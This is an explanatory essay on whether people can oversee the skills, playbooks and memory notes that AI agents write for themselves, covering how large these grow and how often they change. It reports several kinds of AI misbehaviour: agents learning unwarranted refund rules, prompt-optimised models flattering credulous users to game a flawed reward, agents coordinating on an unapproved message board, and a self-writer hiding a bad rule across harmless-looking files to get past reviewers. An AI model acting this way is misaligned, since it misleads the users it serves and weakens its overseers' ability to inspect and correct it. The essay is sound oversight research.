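# Human oversight of agent instructions and procedures that AI systems write for themselves

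## Instructions that AI agents write for themselves

Self-written instructions are texts that an AI system writes or rewrites and that later guide its own behaviour or that of other AI systems. They are written by AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to work through a task step by step with tools such as a web browser, a file system or a company's order database. After a task, an agent may write down what worked, what failed and what the user corrected, then load that text when a similar task comes up. Most of this text is ordinary prose saved in files that people can read, but it is much less clear how much oversight reading them provides once they grow long.

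A language model's behaviour depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers learned in training, and they normally stay fixed once a company has released the model. The context is all the text the model receives for a task, including standing instructions, retrieved documents, tool descriptions and the conversation so far. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, describes today's agents as "weights plus context" and points out that two copies of one model can act like different agents if their contexts differ.

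An improvement can therefore go into the model's weights or its context. Changing the weights means further training, which needs carefully chosen data and human evaluation each time, and a company with millions of users also has to decide whose experience should go into the shared model. Changing the context can be as simple as adding a line to a file. Wang (2026) writes in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* that an agent can get better at its job without a new model, for instance by learning to choose the right tool. Letta argues that when a company moves to a newer model, it loses whatever it trained into the old weights but can pass the notes on to the new model.

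### The write-and-reload loop

An agent usually starts a session with nothing left over from the last one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that each session of its programming agent, Claude Code, begins with an empty context, and that files carry knowledge from one session to the next.

Agents fill such files by repeating four steps. First, the agent attempts a task. It then reflects: the model receives a record of the attempt, with any information about the outcome, and generates a written diagnosis. Based on the diagnosis, it writes a new instruction or edits an old one. On the next task of that kind, the instruction goes back into the context, and the model acts on it. In its opening dialogue, *Memento-Skills* (2026) summarizes the loop as "Read from memory. Act. Get feedback. Write to memory. Repeat."

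Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, express the same idea as a formula:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ stands for the changeable parts of the agent (its model, memory, tools and workflow), τ for the record of what it did on a task, and r for the feedback it got. The function f turns these into the updated agent θ′. When an agent learns only by writing, f changes the stored text but not the model. The formula helps locate mistakes. The record τ may lack the decisive fact, the feedback r may reward the wrong thing, or f, in practice a language model reviewing the case, may draw a bad lesson from a good record.

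Feedback can be a test result, a customer's rating or the model's own criticism of its work. Many systems add a selection step. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) describes a proposer that writes candidate prompts, skills or memories, and a system that accepts those that score higher. Other systems use no feedback. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026), models repeatedly rewrote skills written by experts without trying them on any task, which made the skills worse.

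Products differ in when agents write their instructions. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* creates skills from experience and revises them while using them. According to *Skills System*, a page of the Hermes documentation, the agent writes a skill after it completes a complex task with five or more tool calls, finds a way past errors, is corrected by a user on its approach, or discovers a non-obvious workflow. For a small fix, it replaces only a passage of the existing file.

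Some agents also tidy their notes between sessions. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) calls this "dreaming", and *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT has a dreaming system too. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's tests in which dreaming helped. While playing the video game Pokémon Red, Claude noted the position of a building wrongly, and the note repeatedly led it into the same trap on the map. During dreaming, Claude compared the note with the original log of the game, found the mistake and rewrote the line, after which it got through. The correction depended on the log, because the note by itself gave no sign of being wrong.

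By mid-2026, AI agents commonly wrote instructions for themselves. Letta listed memory management, dreaming and skill learning as central features of Claude Code, OpenClaw and other agent products.

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that creates a new skill whenever none of its stored ones fits the task. The agent first specifies the skill's purpose, inputs and expected outputs. The system then generates the main instruction file, plans which scripts, data and tests the skill needs, and generates them. If the skill contains code with tests, the system runs the tests in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and stores the skill only once they pass. If a test fails, the model receives the error message, patches the skill and tries again. For skills made only of text, which have no such tests, the system relies on what the paper calls weaker signals,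 such as how the task that prompted the skill went. The automatic checks are therefore weakest for plain-language procedures, which a person would find easiest to read.

### Skills, context files, playbooks and memory notes

Self-written instructions come in four main forms.

| Form | What it holds | Who usually writes it | When the agent loads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts and reference files | People, agents, or people first and agents later | Name and description at start-up, the rest when a task calls for it |
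| Context file | Standing facts and rules for a project | People, sometimes starting from an agent's draft | At the start of work |
| Playbook | A growing list of strategies and warnings | The agent | With each task |
| Memory notes | Corrections, preferences, decisions, pointers to information | The agent | An index at the start, details on demand |

A skill is a folder centred on a file named SKILL.md. Anthropic devised the format and published it in December 2025 as an open standard, Agent Skills, which many other products now support. The file opens with a name and a short description. At start-up the agent loads only those two items for each skill in its skill library, the set of skills it can choose from. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md. That file may point to others, which the agent opens only if it needs them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for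 the real world with Agent Skills* gives the example of a skill for PDF documents. The skill's instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, which Claude opens when it has a form to fill in. The skill also includes a script that Claude can run without reading the code.

This arrangement keeps the context small and removes any practical limit on how much text a skill can hold. It also makes outside review harder, because a reviewer has to find out which files the agent opened to know which instructions governed a particular task.

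Researchers also use the word "skill" for many other things. Li (2026) counted six senses in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026. The senses range from program code and SKILL.md folders to small add-ons to a model's weights, which nobody can read as text. In *SoK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish skills, which hold a way of acting that the agent can reuse, from tools, which perform a single operation; plans, which serve one task; and episodic memories, which record what happened.

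Context files are the form of instructions that people still mostly write themselves. Claude Code reads one named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and other coding agents also use AGENTS.md. Anthropic advises users to add to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. This is the same write-and-reload loop, except that a person does the writing. Users can also run a command that has Claude generate a first version from the project's code. Anthropic warns that Claude treats these files as "context, not enforced configuration", meaning that the model tries to follow them but no software forces it to.

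In Claude Code, Claude writes memory notes itself, by default, when it works on a user's own machine. The notes cover the user's role and preferences, corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, ongoing work, and where to look things up. An index file lists the notes, and Claude opens individual ones as needed. They stay on the machine where Claude wrote them, so a colleague working on the same project from another computer doesn't see them.

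A playbook is like memory notes, except that the model receives it with every task. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), each playbook entry holds one strategy, concept or common failure, along with counts of how often the agent found the entry helpful or harmful.

People and AI often write these instructions together. An expert may write a skill that a model revises, or a model may draft a context file that a programmer corrects. Anthropic hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Studies of instruction files cover text written by people, by AI or by both, and a finding about one kind may not apply to another, so any result should be reported with a note of who wrote the files. For example, Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which curated skills helped agents but self-generated ones slightly hurt them.

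### A refund skill with a faulty fourth rule

Take a made-up case, a customer-service agent at an online shop. One of its skills has the description "Use when a customer asks for money back." A manager at the shop wrote its three rules:

> 1. Refund any unused item that the customer sends back within 30 days of delivery.
> 2. If an item arrived damaged, ask for a photo and refund it in full.
> 3. Pass any refund above $200 to a member of staff.

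One day a customer asks for money back on a $60 kettle, 41 days after delivery, and mentions having shopped there for years. The agent refuses under rule 1. A member of staff steps in and grants the refund, because the manufacturer has recalled that kettle, but types no reason into the case record. The record now holds a late request, a long-standing customer, a refund and a five-star rating. The agent reflects on it, takes the customer's loyalty for the reason, and adds a rule:

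> 4. If the customer has shopped with us for more than two years, refund the item even after the 30 days have passed.

The shop has no such policy. But rule 4 is short, clear and specific, and a real shop might well treat its regulars this way, so a reader can't spot the mistake from the wording alone. The skill also omits the lesson that the case did contain, that customers can return recalled goods at any time. From the next session on, the agent loads all four rules and refunds regular customers who ask too late.

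Something close to this happened in an experiment by Shao and colleagues, who simulated 100 rounds of conversation between a service agent and its users and tested the agent on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when safety suddenly collapsed. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then adopted a rule of thumb linking refunds to high ratings. This was a simulation with few test requests, so it does not establish how often this happens in real shops. The refund skill is also easier for a person to check, because rule 4 is written down, whereas the simulated agent's memory consisted of stored past cases with no such rule to find.

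Suppose the shop keeps its skills under version control, so that a program such as Git stores every version of each file. The agent's edit then appears as a diff, which shows the lines that changed between two versions. Here, the diff shows one new line with a plus sign in front of it. The agent can submit the edit as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before anyone accepts it into the shop's files. The manager who opens the pull request sees rule 4, but sees the kettle case only if someone has attached it. Plenty of self-written text never goes through a pull request. Claude Code, for example, saves its memory notes during a session and displays a message such as "Saved 2 memories".

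### What counts as an audit

Someone who reports having "checked" the refund skill may have opened it, understood it, judged it or approved it. Opening the file puts the text on a screen. Understanding it means being able to work out what the agent will do, for example that a customer of three years who asks on day 45 now gets a refund. Judging it means deciding whether the rules are true, complete and justified. To judge rule 4, a reviewer has to know the shop's policy, look at the kettle case and think carefully enough to notice that recalls are missing. Approving it lets the change take effect, and a manager can do that with one click without opening, understanding or judging the file.

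An audit here means a check in which a person understands and judges the instructions. Software can easily log who opened a file or approved a pull request, but not whether that person understood the text or judged it well. Counts of views and approvals are therefore weak evidence of an audit.

The word is used more loosely elsewhere. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code uses it in a heading about browsing and editing memory files, and in the name of a command that makes Claude search instruction files for outdated or contradictory content and propose edits. Claude might flag the tension between rules 1 and 4 in such a search, but it could not tell which rule the shop wants unless the shop's policy is in another file it can read. Anthropic's advice on skills from less trusted sources is closer to the stricter sense. Anthropic advises users to read the files in the folder, work out what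 the skill does, and look closely at its code and any instructions to contact outside servers. That advice is aimed at malicious skills. Rule 4 contains no code and no instruction to contact a server, so a reader has to know about the kettle to catch it.

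## The case for checking an agent by reading its instructions

The manager who reads the refund skill wants to know what the agent will do, and to stop it from doing the wrong thing. If the agent gets no other oversight, the manager is relying on an argument with five premises:

1. The agent keeps what it learns in use as text that people can open.
2. The text governs the agent's behaviour in the way it reads.
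3. A competent person can understand the text.
4. In the time available, that person finds the faults that matter.
5. Someone corrects the faults that the person finds.

Therefore, reading the text is enough for oversight.

If any one of these fails, rule 4, which wrongly gives long-standing customers late refunds, could stay in place. The agent might have kept the lesson somewhere the manager can't open, or it might apply the rule more widely than the wording suggests. The manager might not work out how rule 4 changes rule 1, or might run out of time before looking up the kettle case. The manager might also spot the mistake and mention it to a colleague, but nobody edits the file.

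Because the premises form a chain, small weaknesses multiply. Suppose that, for any given fault, each premise holds nine times in ten when the ones before it have held. The share of faults that someone ends up correcting is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

and about two faults in five stay in place. These figures are invented, but they show how much the word "enough" demands. A person can reject the conclusion and still think that reading is well worth doing. In fact, most of the people who favour readable memory make a comparative claim, that text is a safer place for an agent's learning than weights are.

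### Why some researchers want agents to learn in text

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini gave an early philosophical version of the argument in 2023, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They discuss agents built around a language model, with files of ordinary sentences that serve as beliefs, desires and plans. They concede that the network producing a plan is opaque, but so are a human planner's neurons, and people still explain each other's actions by citing reasons. They argue that people can learn what such an agent is planning by reading the sentences in its memory. In one worked example, they cut the probability that an AI would permanently disempower humanity if it began to pursue power from 40% to 4%, because they reasoned that people or simpler AI systems could detect and disable an agent whose plans are in plain language.

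Caleb Biddulph, an AI safety researcher, applied the idea to current products in a comment on the forum LessWrong. Biddulph wrote that Claude Code already learns from experience, if crudely, and that its memories are English prompts, so "we can simply read its memory" to check whether it has learned anything objectionable. Biddulph added that some of the memory is program code, in languages people can read. The exception is steganography, the hiding of a message inside innocent-looking text, which Biddulph thought unlikely for now. Biddulph also wrote that text is easier to debug, needs no new model architecture and, as Letta also argues, carries over to the next model.

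Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, compared learning in a model's weights with learning in its prompt. They set up tasks with a flawed scoring rule and used one of two methods to improve the model's score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In GEPA, another model repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps versions that score better. In one task, simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true. The scoring rule rewarded sensible answers to users who were sceptical of AI, but rewarded agreement with users whose past conversations showed that they trusted AI blindly.

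Both methods could teach the model to exploit the flaw. After reinforcement learning, the model's written reasoning rarely explained why it contradicted some users and flattered others, but the optimised prompts usually did. Biddulph's post about the project, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, reproduces one that instructed the model to sort users into sceptics and believers, then debunk the sceptics' suspicions and validate the believers'. Deleting such passages reduced the bad behaviour and kept useful instructions, and there is no simple way to make the same edit to a model's weights.

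This is good evidence that a lesson can be visible in text when it would be hidden in weights. It is weaker evidence about human readers, because language models did most of the reading. A model judged whether each prompt mentioned the exploit, and its labels agreed with those of two human annotators 88% of the time. The model that removed the bad passages knew which exploit to look for, whereas the shop's manager would have no list of known faults. Most runs also asked GEPA to look for exploits, although a further comparison suggests that its prompts remain easier to monitor without that request.

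In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), a series of posts, Rohan Subramani and colleagues propose a research agenda based on the preference for text. Continual learning is their term for lasting changes that an agent undergoes while in use. They want developers to make the safety-critical changes in text where possible, and to keep memories readable even if the process that writes them is not. One post in the series, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, says that with text, people can read how an agent's goals have shifted, a filter can check what the agent retained as well as what it saw, and an operator can remove the memories if the agent has drifted too far. The post also says text is more dangerous in one way, because an agent whose learning is all stored in ordinary files can copy itself by copying those files, without having to steal any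 weights.

### The forecast that learning will move into weights

None of this helps if the most useful learning can't be written down. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that real learning has to change the weights. Byrnes says no system of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert. In the discussion below the post, Byrnes proposes training a model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks into its context and asking it to extend the subject. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. A reader must already understand matrices to follow the chapter on eigenvectors, but the model's weights stay the same throughout, and each step allows only a limited number of operations in sequence. On this argument, the model couldn't follow its own notes on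 the subject either.

A commenter replied that notes can get around this limit. A model can work out an idea, write an explanation suited to itself, and start the next step from that explanation, and training could make it better at this. The commenter agreed that models of the time would fail the test, but doubted that automating AI research requires learning that deep. The dispute is over whether a written explanation can substitute for an acquired concept. Nobody had run the experiment when they wrote, so the exchange settles little about future models.

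*Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the opposite forecast to Byrnes's. Its author expects short notes, longer documentation on disk and a large context window to replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Each new model would inherit and compress the previous model's notes. On this view, notes worked poorly at first because the model writing them has to guess what a fresh copy of itself won't know, which is hard.

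*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on a small model, Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology. GEPA raised accuracy on the finance questions by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the prompt was optimised for biology. A playbook did a little better, but its accuracy also fell at that point. The only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting level changed the model's weights, training it to stay close to its own earlier answers while it learned the new material.

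Playbooks did better in a test closer to an agent's work, in which the model's earlier actions changed the situation it faced next. There, both a playbook and ordinary weight training beat the untrained model at every length of task sequence. A larger model might also make better use of written lessons than Qwen3-8B did. The results therefore support dividing the work between playbooks and weight training more than relying on either alone. Biddulph and Carroll also expect such a division, since no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning in two of their three tasks.

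Competition could still push developers to have agents learn through weight updates instead of text. Subramani and colleagues see a strong case that some parts of effective learning need such updates, and they warn that agents that learn only in text might lose out to rivals. Knoche, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, thinks learning in weights during use may be closer than people commonly assume. A company that switched to it could keep publishing a readable skill library while the important lessons accumulated in the weights.

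### Where premise 1 holds

Whether an agent stores what it learns as text that people can read depends on how its developer built it. Subramani and colleagues list five parts of an agent that can undergo lasting changes during use: the weights, the context, memory banks, tools, and the scaffold, which is the program that decides when to call the model and what to give it. A person can read the context if the system keeps a record of it, and a programmer can read tools and scaffolds because they are code. Memory banks may hold sentences, but they may also hold a network's internal activations, which look like long lists of numbers. Researchers have methods for studying weights, and some weight changes may turn out to be interpretable, but a manager can't read them the way they would read a skill.

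Premise 1 is true of the skills, context files, playbooks and memory notes of today's agents, because they are text. It is false of anything an agent learns through its weights. It can also fail for plain English that is stored where an overseer doesn't expect it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had approved. Anyone with access could have read the board, but only after learning that it existed. An overseer who relies on premise 1 therefore needs a complete list of the places where an agent can leave text for a later session or another agent, and a way to notice new ones.

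The premise also covers only what the agent learns in use, because habits from the model's original training need no written instruction. In an early version of one of their tasks, Biddulph and Carroll found that the model seldom criticised its own answers regardless of the prompt, so the optimised prompts did not need to mention that fault.

### Three agents that behave identically

Suppose the shop can choose between three customer-service agents. They give the same answer to every request, including the same wrong refunds to long-standing customers. The first learned its job through changes to its weights and has no written instructions. The second follows 10 pages of instructions, and the third follows 10,000. Assume the instructions actually control what the second and third agents do, so that premises 1 and 2 hold for both.

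Tests of behaviour can't tell the three agents apart, so any difference in how well the shop can oversee them has to come from what people can do with the text. At 500 words a page and 250 words a minute, the manager can read the second agent's instructions in 20 minutes. Reading the third agent's once, without stopping to look anything up, would take about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Some faults can also be found only by comparing two passages, as when rule 4 undercuts rule 1. Ten pages contain 45 pairs to compare, and 10,000 pages contain almost 50 million.

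The third agent still has an advantage over the first. When a customer complains, the manager can search the agent's instructions for "years" or "loyal", find the faulty rule and delete it. If the shop keeps old versions, the manager can also see when the rule was added. But searching helps much less when the manager has no particular fault in mind and wants to know whether anything is wrong. In that case, the manager may know hardly more about the 10,000 pages than about the first agent's weights.

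The second and third agents are both readable in principle, because a competent person could open and follow every sentence of their instructions. Only the second is likely to be audited in practice, with somebody understanding and judging the whole text. Readability in principle depends only on the text, but an audit also depends on the reader, the time available and what the reader can look up. An argument for putting what an agent learns into text rather than weights establishes readability in principle, but not premises 3 and 4, which are about auditing.

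Biddulph's reasoning fits the second agent well. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* points out that each run of prompt optimisation yields one prompt, so a person should be able to inspect it carefully. An agent that writes after every task produces much more to read. *Prosaic Continual Learning* imagines one that does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of notes each time. By the post's conversion, that is about 6,000 words a day, or 12 pages. One agent would need more than two years to fill 10,000 pages, but a hundred agents writing to a shared library would need little more than a week. The author made these numbers up and calls them close to a worst case, since notes could be a tenth as long.

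### The assumption of an honest writer

The five premises assume that a fault in the instructions is an honest mistake, like rule 4. They leave out the case of a writer that is trying to get a bad instruction past the reader.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini address this possibility. They assume that nobody tells the language model that its outputs drive an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead and wouldn't know how its answers would steer the agent. They add that a model with fixed weights could pursue a long-term plan only by storing it in the agent's memory, where it "would not be secret". The first assumption no longer holds for many agents, because a model instructed to write a skill for later sessions has been told that its words will guide behaviour. The second point is stronger, because the plan does have to be stored somewhere, but a file can contain a plan that a reader wouldn't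 recognise as one.

Biddulph's exception for steganography concerns the extreme case, in which text steers a model without conveying anything to a person. This is possible, as *Evil twins are not that evil* (2025) shows by analysing machine-generated prompts that look like gibberish but have predictable effects on language models. Gibberish in a refund skill would attract attention, so a more practical trick would be to spread the bad instruction over several sensible ones. One file might tell the agent to use discretion with late returns, another might define discretion as weighing the customer's history, and a third might count two years of purchases as a strong history. A reviewer would pass each sentence on its own, even though together they amount to rule 4. Text can also become hard to read without any bad intent. *Prosaic Continual Learning* warns that if developers train models to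 write short, effective notes, the notes may become too dense for people to follow easily.

The assumption matters because most evidence on human reviewers comes from bugs that programmers wrote by accident, or from faults that experimenters planted without trying to outwit a particular reader. Recall, the share of the faults present that a reviewer finds, is therefore an upper bound for cases where a capable writer wants a fault to survive. Such a writer can choose the wording, file and moment that make reviewers least likely to notice the fault. The writer can also imitate an honest mistake, and so never has to accept a higher chance of discovery than that mistake would carry.

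The bound assumes the same readers, the same amount of time, and a writer who knows how the readers work. A clumsy attacker may be easier to catch than a writer who makes an honest mistake, since a command to send customer records to an unknown server stands out more than rule 4 does. Reviewers who suspect deception may also read more carefully. But if reviewers miss half of the honest mistakes in a long document, nobody should expect them to catch more than half of the faults that a skilled writer has hidden in it. Even if they catch nearly all of the honest mistakes, that is reassuring only about writers that aren't trying to deceive them.

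## How large self-written instructions become

The 10,000-page agent was a thought experiment. The playbooks and skills that researchers have measured are far shorter, and a person could read most of them in one sitting. But a set of instructions can be small in one respect and large in another, so it helps to keep four kinds of size apart:

- **Loaded text** is what the agent has in its context for one task.
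- **Library text** is everything the agent could load, including skills it hasn't used for months.
- **Rate of change** is how often people or agents add, edit or delete instructions.
- **Interactions** are combinations of rules that can affect each other, as when rule 4 of the refund skill undercuts rule 1.

The shop's manager could read the refund skill in half a minute, but would still have 200 other skills, ten edits a day and thousands of pairs of rules to check.

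### How ACE builds a playbook

Zhang and colleagues designed Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) to grow a playbook from experience. It gives a language model three roles. The Generator attempts a task with the current playbook in its context and marks which entries were helpful or misleading. The Reflector extracts lessons from the record of the attempt, revising them up to five times. The Curator turns the lessons into a few compact entries.

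An ordinary program then merges these entries into the playbook. Each entry has an identifier, so the program can append new entries and update old ones in place, for instance by raising an entry's helpful or harmful count. To remove duplicates, it converts each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then merges entries whose numbers are close. It can do this after every addition or only when the playbook no longer fits in the context. In the second case, the playbook can become very long before the program trims it.

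Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores in simulated apps for email, payments and music. After learning from 90 training tasks, the agent took in about 24,900 tokens at each step of a new task, compared with 11,300 for the same agent without ACE. The researchers attribute the extra text to the playbook. If the playbook accounts for all of it, the agent kept roughly 150 tokens per training task, near the low end of the range that *Prosaic Continual Learning* considered.

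### Context collapse

ACE makes small additions because rewriting everything can delete most of the memory and make the agent less accurate. An earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, has the model rewrite its whole memory at each step. In one AppWorld run that Zhang and colleagues examined, the memory had reached 18,282 tokens by step 60, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the memory as 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any notes.

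The ACE paper calls this context collapse. We can't tell from a single run how often it happens. The paper also compares two versions of ACE on AppWorld. The version with small additions completed 76.2% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 67.3% for the version without them.

The same episode looks different to someone who has to read the notes. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. OpenAI gives three-quarters of a word per token as a rough average for English. Before the collapse, then, one reading of the memory would have taken nearly an hour:

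18,282 tokens × 0.75 ≈ 13,700 words

13,700 words ÷ 238 words a minute ≈ 58 minutes

Reading the notes straight through would have taken 58 minutes before the rewrite and 23 seconds afterwards. The rewrite made them easy to read by removing information the agent needed. The 58 minutes also don't include time to look up a past case or compare two entries. Agents' notes often include code snippets, which neither average describes.

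### Whether models need the length

Zhang and colleagues argue for long playbooks. They write that people often benefit from a concise generalisation, whereas language models do better with long, detailed contexts and can work out for themselves what is relevant. If they are right, making a playbook longer can improve performance while making human oversight harder. A developer who competes on scores will keep an entry that helps the agent on one task in a thousand, because it still raises the average score, but everyone who audits the playbook has to read that entry.

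The paper's main results fit the claim. On AppWorld, ACE raised the agent's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method that favours brevity, reached 46.4%. But ACE and GEPA differ in much more than length, so the comparison can't show that length made the difference.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the playbook's length limit. The task was to label figures in financial reports, and the program pruned the playbook when it passed 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 tokens. Accuracy was 78.6%, 78.4% and 78.3% respectively, against 70.7% without a playbook. Allowing ten times as much text did not improve accuracy, and a person could read 10,000 tokens in about half an hour. Zhang and colleagues also concede that some jobs need very little text, and that one reusable rule may be enough for a number puzzle called Game of 24. Long instructions are therefore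 easiest to justify where an agent depends on many particular facts, such as the quirks of each app's commands, but even there nobody has shown that it needs more than a person could read in an hour.

Long instructions cost less to run than their length suggests, because companies that run models can store the computation for text the model has already processed and reuse it. When Zhang and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 92% of input tokens came from such a store, which cut the bill for input by 83%. This doesn't reduce the reading for people, and someone who returns to a long playbook after a month will have to reread much of it.

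A good score also doesn't mean that the entries are sound. In one test on the financial task, Zhang and colleagues told the Reflector to produce a harmful lesson at every fifth step. Accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%, still well above the 70.7% without a playbook. It dropped below that level only when every lesson was harmful. This suggests the agent is robust, but it also means that a long playbook can contain many bad entries while the agent still scores well.

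### Playbooks and skills in practice

Some working playbooks are short. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Morgan Stanley system that runs research experiments without human help. A Strategist agent proposes experiments, and Worker agents carry them out. The Strategist records the findings in a playbook, which the system includes in every later call to the Strategist or a Worker. By experiment 50, Claude Opus 4.6 had written a playbook of about 2,500 words on training a small language model, and GPT-5.2 had written one of about 800 words on forecasting road traffic.

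These playbooks grew quickly over the first 15 experiments. The Strategist then mostly consolidated them and sometimes withdrew its own advice. For example, Opus first recommended deeper networks, then noted that they were too deep for the time available. Each playbook started empty and covered at most 50 experiments, so these figures don't show what an agent would accumulate over a year.

It is also unclear how much the text helped. In the language-model task, where lower scores are better, GPT-5.2 reached 0.970 with a playbook and 0.994 without one. But five runs with a playbook ranged from 0.964 to 1.020, so the difference could be chance.

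Even a short playbook can steer a lot of work. After about ten experiments on the traffic task, Opus's playbook listed one type of model as the clear winner. The Strategist spent nearly all the remaining experiments refining that type and never tried the one that worked best for GPT-5.2. A person could read that sentence in the playbook in seconds, but would need to know the alternatives to see what was missing.

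Most public skills are short as well. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, collected 138,133 distinct SKILL.md files and found a median length of 687 words. The format's specification recommends keeping the body under 500 lines, which 10.4% of the files exceed. At least 14.4% carry an explicit sign that AI generated them. For the rest, readers usually can't tell from the file alone whether a person or an agent wrote it.

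Longer skills had more defects, with an average of 4.76 in those over 500 lines and 1.48 in those under 50. This is partly because some of the 31 automatic checks flag length itself or too many examples. The checks look for patterns such as a missing description or an exposed password, and would not detect a false rule like rule 4. The figures therefore show that long skills break more formatting and safety guidelines, but not whether they give more wrong instructions.

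Word counts for SKILL.md files also leave out everything else in the folder. In *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) recorded about 7.3 million files and subfolders stored alongside 1.9 million distinct skills, nearly four per skill.

The GitSkills dataset gives the best estimate of how many skills exist. In July 2026, nine months after Anthropic introduced the skill format, Destefanis and colleagues found 3,797,117 SKILL.md files in 282,200 public repositories (project folders) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Many were copies, and 1,877,981 were distinct. The true total is higher because the search couldn't cover private repositories and missed some public ones.

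Repositories average about 13 files each, and no agent loads millions of skills. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' smaller collection, almost half the repositories contributed one skill, while the largest contributed 17,284. Copying could also save reviewers work, since they would need to read identical text only once. But two identical SKILL.md files may come with different scripts or reference documents, so approving one folder doesn't automatically cover the other.

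An auditor cares about how much text one agent can draw on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues mention a user who complained that 28 skills installed as plugins totalled 34,000 tokens and delayed start-up by more than four minutes. The table compares reading times at 238 words a minute, assuming 0.75 words per token where only a token count is available. The library in the last row is made up.

| Text | Approximate words | Time to read once |
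|---|---|---|
| Public skill of median length | 690 | 3 minutes |
| AlphaLab playbook on traffic | 800 | 3 minutes |
| AlphaLab playbook on language models | 2,500 | 11 minutes |
| ACE playbook at a 10,000-token limit | 7,500 | 32 minutes |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet memory before its collapse | 13,700 | 58 minutes |
| The 28 plugin skills | 25,500 | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 200 skills of 687 words each | 137,000 | 9 hours 37 minutes |

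A determined reader could read all of these. Studies of the readability of context files address whether that reader would understand the text.

### How often the text changes

Reading 200 skills once might take a little over a working day, but skills change over time. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of 84,200 skills on GitHub up to April 2026. After creation, 58.5% of the skills changed fewer than five times, while 4% changed more than 20 times. The changes came in bursts, and 83.1% of them came within a week of the previous one.

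The study included only skills with more than three commits (saved changes), so the typical public skill probably changes less than this. The most frequently changed skills are also among the largest. Of those that changed more than 20 times, 86.9% came with extra documents, scripts or other project files.

Occasional reviews are less useful when edits come in bursts. A manager who checks once a month will often see only the combined result of several edits, and the agent may already have worked from versions that nobody examined.

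Huang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the edits to 5,628 of the more active skills. Most of the common kinds of edit added knowledge, refined a procedure or updated the skill to match a changed tool. Only 13.13% of edits simplified the text or removed something unnecessary. The model's labels matched human labels about 82% of the time. The figures suggest a tendency to add, but they don't measure growth because they count edits rather than words, and one large deletion could outweigh a dozen additions.

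### Rules that affect each other

The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the text. Any two rules could conflict, and *n* rules form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The refund skill's four rules form six pairs. A hundred rules form 4,950 and two hundred form 19,900, so doubling the rules roughly quadruples the comparisons. If a reader could judge each pair in ten seconds, checking a hundred rules would take almost 14 hours, and checking two hundred would take about 55.

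Nobody would check every pair, because the rules in most pairs are unrelated. A rule about damaged goods can't conflict with one about the format of invoices. If the hundred rules fell into ten unrelated topics of ten rules each, only 450 pairs would remain to check. But the rules have to be sorted correctly, and some faults arise only from three or more rules together. Checking every pair would miss the trick of spreading a bad instruction over three harmless-looking files, and a hundred rules make 161,700 groups of three.

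Whole skills can also interfere with each other. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed which skills Claude Code would load in thousands of public projects. They estimate that nearly one in four installed skills is installed alongside another that does the same job.

In one test, a project had a skill called checkpoint for saving a note about unfinished work. The skill forbade any change to the project's version history, and the agent obeyed when this was the only skill. When the researchers added a similar skill without the ban, the agent used that one and committed the work to the history. It completed the task both times and didn't mention which skill it had used. A reviewer who had read only the first skill would have wrongly expected the agent to leave the history unchanged.

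Checking every such overlap was too much work even for the researchers. Their search found 822,109 candidate pairs of similar skills in the public collection, and they had a language model judge a sample of 3,754.

### What pruning and retrieval limit

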